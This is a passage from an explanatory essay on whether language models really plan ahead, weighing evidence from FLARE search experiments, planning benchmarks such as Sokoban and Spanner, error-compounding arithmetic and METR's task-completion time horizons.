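| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

The small Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points.

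FLARE also uses far more computation than the single-step rule, about 21,000 tokens per question for the small Llama model. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since beam search and lookahead stopped improving at lower accuracy when given larger budgets. But FLARE both looks further ahead than those methods and compares whole paths instead of adding up the scores of single links. Some of the gain may therefore come from evaluating the same paths more accurately.

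### A rule that the experimenters imposed

Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the program imposed the single-step rule. It asked the language model for scores and took the highest one, so the model had no chance to write that English was a dead end and go back. The four-in-a-row players could write as much as they liked, so the finding that their moves fit a myopic rule describes how they play when no such rule is imposed. The graph experiments show how the rule hurts a player that follows it, but not that a reasoning model does follow it.

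Wang and colleagues' own results from ALFWorld suggest otherwise. In this text-based household simulation, an agent completes chores by moving around and handling objects, and some plausible actions make the task impossible. On 200 tasks, ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded 61.3% of the time, or 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any external search, less than one task below the FLARE result. They credit the trained agent with partial lookahead. That seems reasonable, but it would mean that reasoning in text can do at least some of what they say requires a separate planner.

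Replanning may also help on ALFWorld. An agent that used tree search and then committed to its whole plan succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, 4.3 percentage points below FLARE, which replans. With 200 tasks, a gap this size could be chance.

### Planning puzzles for models that reason freely

Other behavioural studies let the model choose its own method and check only the finished plan. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested two early versions of o1 this way and found them much more accurate than ordinary language models, though expensive and slow. In a case study, other ways of using computation did just as well for the same price. One such way is to propose plan after plan and have a program check each one, which can work even if the model doesn't look far ahead in any single proposal.

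Newer models solve much harder tasks, including some with natural traps. In Spanner, one of the eight domains Corrêa and colleagues used, a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. Walking on always looks like progress, but a worker who leaves too many spanners behind can't go back for them. LAMA, a widely used planning program, solved 15 of the 45 tasks, and the best conventional planner in this domain solved 38. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45.

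But an agent that picks up every spanner it passes will always avoid this trap without looking ahead. The models may have worked out the rule of picking up every spanner by thinking about the end of the path, or they may have already learned it. Random names made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still solved 44 tasks, while GPT-5 dropped to 38.

Sokoban has no rule this simple, because whether a push is safe depends on the walls and the other boxes. Of these results, the Sokoban ones therefore come closest to a test of lookahead, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on them than the best conventional planner. Gemini and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 tasks, but with random names Gemini solved 14 and GPT-5 only 7.

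In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) simplified Sokoban to separate planning from keeping track of the board. Reasoning models did steadily worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves, which the researchers interpret as a fundamental limit on forward planning. The models improved only modestly when given tools to describe a puzzle in a formal planning language, check the description and solve the puzzle.

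That last result doesn't fit their interpretation well. A solver given a correct description of a simplified puzzle does the planning itself, so it should have helped a great deal if planning were the only obstacle. The models may have had trouble describing the puzzle correctly.

In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for Miconic, a domain in which a lift collects passengers and takes them to their floors, so 25 moves is not a general limit on plan length. But the lift can serve passengers one at a time in any order without getting stuck, so a very long plan may need almost no lookahead.

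### When success falls with depth

Accuracy can also decline on longer problems because of a small, constant error rate per move. If a model gets each move right 98% of the time, it completes 25 moves without an error about 60% of the time and 50 moves about 36% of the time.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, work out a related case in which a model searches a tree but sometimes overlooks a branch. The tree has d two-way decisions from top to bottom and m solutions among its leaves. If the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each decision, its chance of finding a solution is

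p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Decisions (d) | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 40 | 14% | 77% |
| 60 | 5% | 39% |

With ten solutions, the model looks almost perfect up to 20 decisions and then gets much worse, although its search is equally careless throughout. A benchmark with shallow problems would not reveal the weakness, and one with deeper problems could make it look like a sudden limit on planning. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but solutions in the same part of the tree would disappear together, so the real range of near-perfect performance would be shorter.

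To test how completely models search, Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list all the distinct orderings of a list with repeated items. Every model listed a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. This task measures coverage rather than lookahead, because a model listing orderings never has to choose one option over another based on its consequences.

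Lu and colleagues also had the models write their steps in a fixed notation so a program could check them. The errors included skipped branches, returns to the wrong earlier state and repeated attempts. In one Game of 24, a model repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. A test that scored only the answer would count this as a failure to plan, even though the model might have considered the consequences of every attempt. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their errors are weak evidence about current models.

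### Long tasks and deep lookahead

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task they can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability. A horizon of two hours at 50% means the agent should complete half the tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent may need much less time, or more.

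To estimate the horizon, METR times people on software tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b is how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Neither the formula nor the data includes the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

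The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, gave o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

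The time a task takes doesn't determine how far ahead one must plan to complete it, so the 16-hour figure doesn't show that models now look 16 hours ahead. A programmer updating a large program after a change in one of its components can run it, fix the first error message, and repeat until it works. This may take days, but she never needs to think beyond the current error. A chess player may need only a minute to find a combination five moves deep.

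Feedback can greatly lengthen an agent's horizon without any lookahead. A sixteen-hour task has 960 one-minute steps. An agent that could never correct a mistake would need to get each step right about 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of finishing. Another agent might get a step right only 90% of the time, but notice every failure and have five tries at each step. If the attempts are independent, it would fail at a given step once in 100,000 times and complete all 960 about 99% of the time.

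Real agents don't notice every failure, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives this kind of explanation for the growth. It attributes the trend mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

Retrying doesn't help when a mistake is irreversible or discovered too late. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't try again, and one that picks an unsuitable database design may not discover the problem until hundreds of steps later. Some of METR's long tasks may well contain choices like these, so a long horizon isn't evidence that an agent is short-sighted either. But METR groups tasks by how long they take people, and two eight-hour tasks can require very different amounts of foresight.
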